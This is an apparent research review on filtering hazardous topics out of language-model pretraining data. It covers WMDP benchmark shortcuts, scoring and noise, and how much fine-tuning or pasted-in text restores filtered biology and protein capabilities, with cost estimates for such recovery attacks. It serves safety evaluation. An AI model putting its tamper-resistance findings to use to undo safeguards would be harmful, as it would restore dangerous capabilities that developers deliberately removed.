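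The models in these studies used far less training compute than frontier models. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama used about 12,000 times as much as the largest model from Roland and colleagues, and about 1,600 times as much as the 6.9-billion-parameter models from O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one size, so they can't show how results change with scale. Roland and colleagues caution that they haven't tested whether their trend continues at the frontier. Anthropic, which collaborated on their work, has not used the modular method in any of its production models.

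Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses or from a few in its prompt. Filtering would then become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it.

The amount of missed text also grows with the corpus. Suppose 0.25% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is about cybersecurity and a very good filter catches 98% of it. The remaining 2% is 750 million tokens, about three times as much as the cybersecurity collection that Roland and colleagues' unfiltered 5-billion-parameter model trained on. A frontier model trained on the filtered corpus could therefore know more about cybersecurity than their unfiltered model, even if it knew much less than an unfiltered frontier model would. Judging whether the model is dangerous requires knowing its absolute ability, which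 a compute slowdown doesn't measure.

There is little evidence on how missed text affects larger models. Rathi and Radford's classifier made a fair number of mistakes and the slowdown still grew with model size, but they showed this only up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of their training data, so the filter let half of the target text through. The filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, against 0.60 for their modular method, but they tried this only at 400 million parameters. Repeating the experiment at several sizes, with the share of missed text held fixed, would show whether larger models learn more from the text that gets through. Rathi and Radford recommend extending such experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

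## How do the test and the scoring change the reported effect?

The choice of test can change the reported effect more than the choice of filter does. On WMDP's ordinary multiple-choice questions, one of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored about half as far above chance as the model trained on unfiltered data. When they hid the answer options, the model trained on filtered data scored no better than chance.

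### Right answers without the question

Random guessing on WMDP's biology questions scores about 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. The correct answer is often the longest, probably because question writers add qualifications to make it strictly true.

In a test to find questions that models can guess, three large open models received the answer options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. If each model's correct answers had been spread at random across the questions, all three would have been right on only about 179, so some questions are much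 easier to guess than others.

O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 the shortcut questions and the remaining 868 the robust subset. The robust subset is probably the better test, but the division is rough.

Some of the shortcut questions do test biology. One asks what an influenza enzyme does, and only one of the four options describes the enzyme correctly, so a model that knows some virology can pick that option without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, similarly found that on several of them, models that saw only the options often inferred a question close to the original. A high options-only score therefore overstated how many questions had shortcuts.

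The robust subset still contains questions that a model can guess, because a question was dropped only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. Llama 3.3 answered 696 questions correctly this way. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions leaves 291 of the 868 robust questions, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% on the robust subset when they also saw the question, so a robust score of 34% is weak evidence that a filtered model knows any of the material. The comparison is rough, because Llama 3.3 is ten times the size of the filtered models and presumably a better guesser.

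### Two filters change places

Whether the Strong Filter or the Weak Filter looks better depends on the test questions. The Strong Filter applies only the blocklist in both training phases, while the Weak Filter adds the classifier during annealing.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong Filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
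| Weak Filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

On all questions, the Strong Filter model has the lower score and so seems to know less. On the robust questions, the Weak Filter model does. (The Strong Filter's two subset scores imply 39.3% overall instead of 39.91%, so one of its three figures must be slightly off. The ranking flips either way.)

The Weak Filter model got 7 fewer robust questions right than the Strong Filter model, but 31 more shortcut questions. The shortcut questions therefore decide the overall ranking, and without them the two filters would be about equal. The unfiltered model was probably using biology, not just test-taking skill, on many of these questions. The Strong Filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, and it is hard to see how removing biology text would make a model worse at spotting the longest option. If the questions do measure biology, we shouldn't ignore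 them, and the Weak Filter model's 31 extra correct answers may reflect biology that the classifier let back into its annealing data.

This kind of flip may be unusual. *BenchMarker* found that removing shortcut questions and questions that had leaked online did not change the ranking of the models it tested. The two filtered models here have such close scores that a few questions can change their order.

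### Hiding the options

Cloze scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the four answers without ever showing it the options together, which avoids most shortcuts. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so O'Brien and colleagues corrected for length. They also dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

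The cloze set, which doesn't show the answer options, is harder than the full multiple-choice set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full set and 46% on the cloze set. The ranking of models also changes between the two. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, beat the unfiltered baseline by 8 points on the full set but only matched it on the cloze set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat Tulu 3 8B by about 3 points on the full set but trailed it by 3.5 on the cloze set.

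Answering multiple-choice questions is a skill in itself, and some models learn it late. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged about 26% on the standard version of MMLU, which is close to guessing, and 37% on a cloze version. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its cloze score. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss knowledge in a lightly trained model.

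Cloze scoring can miss knowledge too, especially in strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on standard MMLU but only 60.6% on the cloze version. A filtered model that scores 25% on cloze questions may still have knowledge that is only detectable when it can compare the options.

### What a percentage cut means

Chen and colleagues' retained fraction has a simple justification. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

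accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

On this assumption, the unfiltered model above answers 37% of the questions without guessing, and the Strong Filter model answers 20%. Dividing 20% by 37% gives 0.54. The 0.75 cancels out in this division, which leaves the formula that Chen and colleagues use. The "cut" below is 1 minus this ratio.

| Filter and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Drop in points | Retained fraction | Cut |
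|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filter, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Strong Filter, all biology questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 12.9 | 0.54 | 46% |
| Strong Filter, robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 8.5 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Strong Filter, cloze questions | 36.34% | 24.44% | 11.9 | −0.05 | 105% |

Anthropic's filter had less than a quarter of the Strong Filter's effect on the full set of questions when measured by the drop in points, but almost three quarters when measured by the proportional cut. Neither measure alone shows both how little Anthropic's model had to lose and how few points it lost.

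Comparing only the filtered models' scores is no better, because a lower score may not come from filtering. Anthropic's filtered model, at 30.8%, looks safer than the Strong Filter model, at 39.91%, but so does Anthropic's unfiltered model, at 33.7%.

A cut of 105% means that the Strong Filter model scored slightly below the level expected from guessing. It got about 6 fewer cloze questions right than that level, a difference well within chance. Dividing by a small number also magnifies small differences. The Weak Filter model scored 26.77% on the cloze questions, only 2.3 points above the Strong Filter model, but its cut is 21 points smaller, at 84%. Its cut is 42% on the full set and 51% on the robust questions.

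The formula also assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. If a model can rule out two options by their wording, it will score 50% without knowing any answers. Suppose that a model with no biology knowledge could score 35% on the full set through general test-taking skill. The Strong Filter's retained fraction would then be (39.91 − 35) / (52.79 − 35), or 0.28, and the cut would be 72% instead of 46%. Nobody knows the right floor for these models. The longest-option rule scores higher than either filtered model, so neither filtered model was exploiting it fully.

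The two teams also gave different tests. Chen and colleagues asked about CBRN weapons, not just biology, and their standard measure was "few-shot" accuracy, meaning accuracy with some solved examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried prompts with 16 solved examples, but they treated this as an attempt to break the safeguard and reported the result separately from the ordinary score.

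### Sampling error

A test's questions are a sample of those its writers could have asked. For a model with accuracy p on N questions, this sampling gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 1.6 percentage points when p = 0.35 and N = 868.

Comparing two models on the same questions makes the measured difference less noisy, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) der ​ives a rule of thumb from many thousands of such comparisons that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. If each model answered an independent set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large.

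By this rule, the 8.5-point drop from the Strong Filter on robust questions is about five standard errors, so the filter clearly had an effect. The 0.8-point gap between the two filters is half a standard error, so it doesn't show which is better. In the table, the two filters differ clearly only on the shortcut questions, which O'Brien and colleagues set aside. The gap there is 7.7 points, or about three standard errors.

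Chen and colleagues give their two scores as 33.7 ± 0.4% and 30.8 ± 0.4%. If the two errors are independent, the relative error of the retained fraction is

√((0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²) = 0.083,

so the fraction is 0.67 ± 0.055 and the cut is 33% ± 5.5 points. If 0.4 is one standard error, the 95% range for the cut is about 22% to 44%.

They do not say what the 0.4 measures, but it is too small to be ordinary sampling error. At this accuracy, the standard error would be about 0.8 points on all 3,668 WMDP questions, including cybersecurity, and about 1.2 points on biology and chemistry alone. An error of 0.4 would require about 14,000 questions. Perhaps the 0.4 measures how much the score varied when they repeated the test with different solved examples.

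If we instead use the sampling error and Wang's rule, the standard error of the cut is about 8 points with all of WMDP and 12 with only biology and chemistry. The same calculation for the Strong Filter on the full biology set gives 46% ± 4 points. So even if the two teams had used comparable models and tests, we couldn't tell whether a 46% cut was really larger than a 33% cut.

Running the test again can change the result too. O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's robust score as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in different tables, a spread of five questions. Its score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, is 47.08% in one table and 51.87% in another. They don't explain the differences, which may come from evaluation settings. Whatever the cause, a difference of half a point on the robust questions, or of several points on LAMBADA, is weak evidence of a real effect.

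### Training the same model again

Sampling error does not include random variation from training. A different random seed (the number that determines a model's starting weights) or a different order of training text produces a slightly different model. O'Brien and colleagues trained each configuration once, so part of any gap between two filters' results could come from the seed.

Ten 7-billion-parameter models trained by Madaan and colleagues give an idea of how large that part is, because they differed only in their seed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,165 school science questions, they averaged 39.7% with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. Both the number of questions and the accuracy are similar to those for WMDP's biology questions. With that standard deviation, two such models would score about a point apart on average. The 0.8-point gap between the Strong and Weak Filter models is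 smaller than that, while the effect of filtering itself is much larger.

The true figure for filtered models could be somewhat higher, because document filtering changes the order of the data, which Madaan and colleagues kept fixed. But order is not the only important factor. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and that it still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

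Retraining large models to measure noise takes a lot of compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate it from a single training run. They trained 20 models of about a billion parameters, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. The tests on which these models' scores differed were also those on which a single model's score fluctuated near the end of training. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of one run's last 30 saved versions spanned 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues have released intermediate versions of most of their models, so anyone could make this estimate for the robust and cloze questions. The estimate might be too low, because the learning rate falls to zero in annealing and the last few versions will be nearly identical.

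Another option is to give the two models in a comparison the same seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra training step on 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. The models without the step averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a group of tests, a spread of 0.5 points. The gain from the step was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a spread of 0.2. Three seeds are not many, but much of the random variation seems to have been shared between the two models and cancelled out. Loss masking, which leaves the flagged tokens in place but doesn't train on them, should suit this approach especially well, because both models can read the same text in the same order.

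Some teams repeat training runs at small model sizes. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of web-page cleaning, trained five 400-million-parameter models on each of two cleaned corpora. Every model trained on one corpus beat every model trained on the other. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five sizes in the Pythia family, whose architecture O'Brien and colleagues used. But the small models that researchers can afford to train many times are also the ones that filtering affects least.

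Fine-tuning may be even noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run changed scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. This is a reason to be cautious about any single attempt to restore a filtered model's full knowledge by fine-tuning.

### When the filter and the test share a source

*Deep Ignorance* built its filter using a set of hazardous papers that includes the papers used to write WMDP's biology questions. The filter is therefore likely to be especially good at finding text that answers this particular test, and more questions and more seeds would not fix that problem.

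As an invented example, suppose a dangerous subject consists of 100 facts, and a test and a filter are both built from papers that cover 40 of them. The filter removes the text on 38 of those 40 facts, but on only 30 of the other 60. The test would suggest that the filter removes 95% of the subject, when it actually removes 68%.

Nobody has measured this effect for WMDP. Its makers didn't publish which question came from which paper, so a developer can't leave the relevant papers out when building the filter. But the questions fall into six topics, such as viral vectors and reverse genetics, so a developer could build a filter from papers on five topics and see how well it removes knowledge of the sixth. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a second test, with 1,000 new questions, to study what happens when a model can read the relevant passage, but they based it on abstracts from the same collection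 of papers, so it has the same problem.

If the aim is to remove exactly what those papers contain, they are the right source for both the filter and the test. But a developer worried about biological weapons has a broader aim, so for them the WMDP result is probably an optimistic estimate.

Chen and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem. They used WMDP questions to generate the harmful documents on which they compared classifiers, and WMDP scores to compare filters and thresholds. The 33% cut was measured on the same test that guided their choice of threshold, so it may be partly luck. The protein researchers largely avoided this problem because they had no classifier to tune.

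### Ignorance or lack of practice

A filtered model could also do badly on a biology test because it was trained on fewer examples of the test's format. The filter removes biology quizzes along with biology papers, so the score might understate the model's knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing anything the blocklist flagged.

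| Model | Robust score before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% |
| Weak Filter | 33.87% | 35.83% |

Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. If the gap came only from a lack of practice, the filtered model should have gained more than the unfiltered one. The Flan questions in the annealing mix had probably already given both models enough practice.

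This is good evidence that the gap reflects knowledge, at least for this format. The extra practice raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points but lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points, even though the practice questions came from MMLU's own training set.

The experiment also shows a weakness of the retained fraction, which always rises when both scores gain the same number of points, making the filter look weaker. The filtered model learned little or no hazardous biology from practice, and the gap in points hardly changed. Yet the retained fraction rose from 0.48 to 0.53, so the cut shrank from 52% to 47%.

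### Accuracy, loss and written answers

Some studies don't rely on multiple-choice accuracy, and their results are even harder to compare across studies. The document filter that Rathi and Radford tested caused a compute slowdown of about 30-fold and left medical exam scores around chance, yet it did less harm to written answers than token filtering did.

These results are compatible. A model that scores around chance on an exam may still know a little medicine, and written answers can reveal this because a model is very unlikely to guess a correct explanation. The questions also differed in difficulty, and knowing a common cause of food poisoning doesn't help much with a medical licensing exam.

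Scores for written answers are also uncertain, partly because a language model grades them. Rathi and Radford write in their text that token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent, but a figure caption gives "up to" 20 times and 3 times. When few answers are correct, a small change in their number can change such a ratio a lot. If a filtered model gets 4 answers in 200 right, getting 2 of those wrong instead would double the reported effect.

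Loss is the least noisy of the three. Heineman and colleagues compared accuracy with a measure based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For each, they divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within one training run. On MMLU, this ratio was 9.8 with accuracy and 35.9 with the probability measure. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 6.6 and 44.8. Accuracy discards information because it marks a question wrong whether the model nearly chose the correct answer or gave it almost no chance.

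But a change in loss has no obvious meaning for someone worried about misuse. Chen and colleagues put both kinds of measure on a common scale, where 1 means no change, and this can mislead. A score of 0.95 means that accuracy fell from 33.7% to about 33.3% on WMDP, or that perplexity rose by 5% on prose. A score of 0 means random guessing on WMDP and doubled perplexity on prose. There is no reason to think that the same drop in score is equally important on both.

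Researchers can in principle convert between loss and accuracy by training a series of unfiltered models and recording both for each. Heineman and colleagues describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom of the curve, loss improves a lot while accuracy stays close to chance. This probably explains how a token filter with a 7,000-fold slowdown and a document filter with a 30-fold slowdown could both leave a model near chance on an exam.

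The conversion gets less reliable with each step. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's results on ARC-Challenge, their error was 2.1% for the probability measure and 9.7% for accuracy. Those were ordinary models from one family, and a filtered model may not follow the same curve. It can be fluent in general English but lack the facts needed to answer a question, so it could have the same loss as a small unfiltered model but a different test score. Converting a 30-fold slowdown on medical text into a drop in WMDP score also requires assuming that medicine and hazardous biology respond to filtering in the same way, which no study has tested.

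## Why do studies disagree about how easily the capability comes back?

A capability comes back easily if a filtered model needs little further training on the missing subject to match an unfiltered one. Developers of open-weight models cannot stop anyone from doing this training, so filtering protects against a determined user only if the training is expensive or the right text is hard to find.

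Published results on recovery differ enormously. In *DETER*, a filtered model matched the unfiltered baseline after training that would take one H100, a common AI chip, roughly two seconds. The largest filtered protein model from Maiwald and colleagues needed 12 to 20 hours on the same chip. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on hazardous biology for about ten chip-hours each and reported that the models still scored well below the baseline. These results are compatible because the studies set different targets for the models to match.

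### What each model had to match

| Filtered model | What it had to match | Further training | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Accuracy on hazardous biology questions | 305 million tokens | No, by their account |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens | Yes |
| The same protein model | Mutation scores on viral proteins | 0.26 to 0.39 billion tokens | Yes |
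| *DETER*, 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Yes |
| *DETER*, 521 million | Loss on correct answers to medical questions | 0.12 million tokens | No |

To try to restore the filtered capability, O'Brien and colleagues trained on the papers behind the WMDP questions, going through them twice over 10,000 steps. The protein researchers trained on the viral proteins that their filter had removed. They estimated that the most expensive recovery cost 47 to 79 dollars, assuming 4 dollars per chip-hour. The protein figures are ranges because the models were tested only every 500 steps or more.

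The restored protein model was a good substitute for the unfiltered one. After Maiwald and colleagues gave both the same additional training on laboratory measurements, the models' mutation scores on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other. However, at 650 million parameters, recovery slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than the filter had changed it.

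### Matching the loss without relearning medicine

The 0.10 million tokens in *DETER* come from PubMed, a public archive of medical papers. The figure is an average over three fine-tuning runs from the same filtered model, each using whichever learning rate worked fastest. That is about 50 passages of 2,048 tokens, or two to three training steps. The filter had removed about 4 billion tokens from the pretraining data, some 40,000 times as many. A model could hardly relearn medicine from so little text, and the paper's other measurements also suggest that this model did not relearn it.

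For the three smaller sizes, the researchers also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions at the moment when the filtered model matched the baseline on PubMed. The table shows how far this loss was above the baseline's. (These figures are for the final version of each model, so they differ slightly from the averages given earlier.)

| Model size | PubMed tokens needed | Excess loss on medical answers before | Excess loss afterwards |
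|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

The filtered models caught up with the unfiltered baseline at predicting medical papers without improving on medical questions, probably because they learned the format of journal articles. PubMed papers have a typical structure, vocabulary and way of reporting statistics, which a model can learn to predict quickly. The baseline had trained on educational web pages and got no practice on PubMed before the comparison. At 1.03 billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed started only 0.21 above the baseline's, so a little familiarity with the format could have closed the gap.

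Fine-tuning both models on the same papers would largely remove this advantage. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison in a different experiment, training the filtered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's mutation score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved, so the gap between the two shrank by only 22%, from 0.116 to 0.091. The 63% is the relevant figure for an attacker who wants to reach a fixed level of ability, while the 22% is a better estimate of how much of the filter's effect the training undid.

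The same experiment shows that harmless fine-tuning can restore some of the missing ability. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the scores on hazardous biology did not change. These findings don't conflict, because predicting mutations in non-viral proteins is much closer to the missing skill than reading general encyclopaedia articles is.

### How much text the attacker supplies

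Studies also differ in how much of the missing material the fine-tuning put back. Viral proteins made up 0.88% of the protein training data. If they were of average length, the unfiltered model was trained on about 2.8 billion tokens of them during pretraining. Restoring the capability in the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens, about 30% to 50% of that amount.

For the biology models, about 1.1% of the pretraining documents were both flagged and on target, as estimated from the blocklist's precision. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 5.5 billion tokens, and fine-tuning supplied only about 6% as many. The papers used for fine-tuning were a far more concentrated source than the web pages, but it is not surprising that they didn't fully restore the capability.

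Data quality matters as well as quantity. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker. They cite the reported cost of the datasets and questions for WMDP, that harmless stand-in, which was over 200,000 dollars. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their 80-dollar figure. They consider this omission reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other kinds of data.

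The effort put into tuning also affects the result. In *DETER*, changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) in both pretraining and fine-tuning roughly doubled the number of tokens the smallest filtered model needed to recover the capability, from 0.13 to 0.27 million. Maiwald and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size, so a more careful attacker might need fewer tokens than they did. They also made their first check after 131 million tokens, over a thousand times the total used for recovery in *DETER*, so they would not have seen a protein model catch up within a few steps.

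### Is filtering harder to undo than unlearning?

Researchers often judge a filter by comparing it with unlearning. Rathi and Radford used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model to produce meaningless internal activity on text about the target subject while processing other text as before. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed until it matched the unfiltered baseline's loss, again using the learning rate that reached that loss fastest.

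At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to regain the capability, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. All three kinds of filtering were harder to undo than RMU, but the advantage was small for document filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, but they report that their filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing post-training safeguards. Their main comparison was with circuit breaking, which also disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text. The subjects and unlearning methods differ between the studies, but the choice of measure may explain much of the contrast. If a model can match the baseline's loss largely by learning the format of medical papers, a filtered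 model and an unlearned one may both reach that loss quickly, and the ratio between the amounts of fine-tuning they need will be small. A test of specific facts should separate them more clearly.

*DETER* applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column below shows what unlearning adds to filtering. Its RMU models needed more tokens than its filtered ones, but for this reason the result does not contradict Rathi and Radford. All figures are millions of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

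| Model size | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and RMU | Document filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the paper, suppression means adding one training step against medicine for every 50 pretraining steps. For the largest model, this raised the number of tokens needed to recover the capability about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, which is still only 0.01% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, mixing documents containing false biology into the annealing data, but found no compelling evidence that it improved on filtering alone.

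The RMU results also show that a model's excess loss before fine-tuning poorly predicts how many tokens it needs to recover the capability. At 1.03 billion parameters, adding RMU raised the excess loss on PubMed about nineteenfold, from 0.21 to 4.05, but the model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover.

Even the two medical studies disagree about the size of one effect. Based on Rathi and Radford's ratios, the model trained with token removal needed almost nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered model. In *DETER*, the largest such ratio is about two. Both studies used the same kind of web text, target subject and fine-tuning data, and *DETER* followed Rathi and Radford's method for token removal. But they differed in the classifiers, the optimiser, the share of text removed and the size of the largest model, among other things, and any of these could have contributed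 to the gap.

### Do larger models need more retraining or less?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rises with model size, and note that this is contrary to the earlier result. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team divided by. For a given model,

share = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens.

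Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, so their largest model was trained on about 30 times as much as their smallest. Fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would therefore fall even if the largest model needed twenty times as many fine-tuning tokens as the smallest. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion pretraining tokens, so their share rises whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens does.

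*DETER* shows how both descriptions can fit the same data. Like Rathi and Radford, it used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Method | Tokens, 113 million parameters | Tokens, 1.03 billion parameters | Share, 113 million parameters | Share, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 0.006% | 0.0005% |
| Document filter and suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 0.017% | 0.010% |

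With suppression, the larger model needed five times as many tokens, but they made up a smaller share of its pretraining total. With the document filter alone, the number of tokens barely changed, and the share fell mainly because pretraining was longer.

A real difference remains, because the protein models did need more tokens as they grew. On viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses, the slowest group to recover, the 150-million-parameter model needed 0.26 to 0.39 billion tokens and the 650-million-parameter model needed 0.92 to 1.05 billion. The trend is less certain above that size, since the 3-billion-parameter model's range of 0.79 to 1.31 billion overlaps with the 650-million-parameter model's. Mutation scores give somewhat better evidence that the trend continues, because after 262 million tokens the 650-million-parameter model had caught up and the 3-billion-parameter model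 had not. Each of these results comes from a single pretrained model.

Maiwald and colleagues explain the rise by the size of the gap. Their larger models learned faster per step, but filtering had also put them further behind. Gap size can't be the only cause, because within one model the largest gap closed first. At 650 million parameters, filtering did by far the most harm to predictions for viruses that infect humans but are not on control lists. Predictions for that group had recovered by the first check, while those for viruses that infect bacteria, with a much smaller gap, took at least seven times as long. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predict best, dominate the group that recovered faster.

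For someone worried about misuse, the total compute needed to restore the capability is more useful to know than the share. A larger model uses more compute for each token, so the total can rise even if the number of tokens stays the same. In the protein experiments, the total rose from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion.

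### Did 305 million tokens undo the biology filter?

O'Brien and colleagues describe their *Deep Ignorance* models as resistant throughout 10,000 steps. Describing the same result, Maiwald and colleagues write that it takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to recover the lost performance, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars.

The original paper supports the second reading. It plots the scores during fine-tuning without listing the final values, but the caption describes the models as tamper-resistant up to 10,000 steps. According to an appendix, the paper's comparison with earlier work reports the length of each full run, not the amount of training that a successful attack needed. The 305 million tokens are therefore the length of the test. If the filtered models were still behind when it ended, these attacks would need more than 305 million tokens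 to recover the capability, and how many more is unknown.

The price estimate itself is sound as the price of one test run. Training compute is about six operations per parameter per token, so a full run used

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.3 × 10^19 operations,

or about 13 exaFLOPs. That is about ten hours on one chip at the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, or 50 dollars at their price for the newer H200 chip. It is also close to the 14 to 24 exaFLOPs that restored their 3-billion-parameter protein model. Similar amounts of compute thus led to recovery in one study and, by its team's account, not in the other.

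Their broader point still holds after the correction. A run ten times as long would cost only about 500 dollars, so compute alone is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues similarly write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. But a longer run on the same papers might still fail, because a model gains less from each further pass over text it has already trained on.

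The results O'Brien and colleagues plot are also probably somewhat optimistic, because they average four attacks on each model. Two of the attacks adjusted all the weights and two trained only small added components. An attacker would pick whichever worked best, so the best single run is more relevant than the average.

The test was still much longer than earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues list ten previous studies that fine-tuned models with at least a billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. The table groups these studies by the longest run each reported.

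| Studies | Most training steps | Most distinct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier studies | 8 to 20 | 2 to 128 |
| Two earlier studies | 398 to 500 | 1,273 to 54,258 |
| Three earlier studies | 1,000 to 1,570 | 628 to 50,000 |
| One earlier study | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Steps are a rough measure of fine-tuning, because a step can process one example or more than a hundred. Counting repeats, O'Brien and colleagues trained on 160,000 examples. Two of the earlier studies may have reached 64,000 in no more than 1,000 steps, if they used their largest batches in their longest runs. By this count, the new test was about 2.5 times as large as the largest earlier one, compared with ten times when measured in steps. A claim that a safeguard survived fine-tuning means little without saying how much fine-tuning was done, because a model that withstands 20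 steps may fail after 200.

### Recovery without an unfiltered twin

All these comparisons need an unfiltered model to match, and for most released models there isn't one. One example is Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viral genomes its developers had excluded. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of the model's dual-use abilities.

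The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach the model at least some of the missing ability, but not how much training it takes to recover all of it, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. The fine-tuned model could have regained a tenth of what the filter removed, or all of it. It could even have done better than an unfiltered model, since fine-tuning concentrates on viruses more than general pretraining does. In the protein study, some restored models did outperform their unfiltered counterparts. For example, a restored model with 650 million parameters was 1.9 percentage points better at predicting which distant parts of viral proteins touch.

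### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model if they can give it the missing text to read. O'Brien and colleagues studied this with their second test, the 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from abstracts of hazardous papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

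The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept them from learning the facts, but they could still understand text about biology. In this setting, an attacker can restore any fact they can find and paste in with almost no effort.

However, the test is easy. Claude was instructed to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so a model could often answer by finding the right sentence. Planning an experiment from twenty papers requires background knowledge that no single abstract supplies, and a filtered model might do much worse at that. The open-book scores show that filtered models can look up a fact in a text they are given, but are weaker evidence that they can work with a whole subject provided this way.

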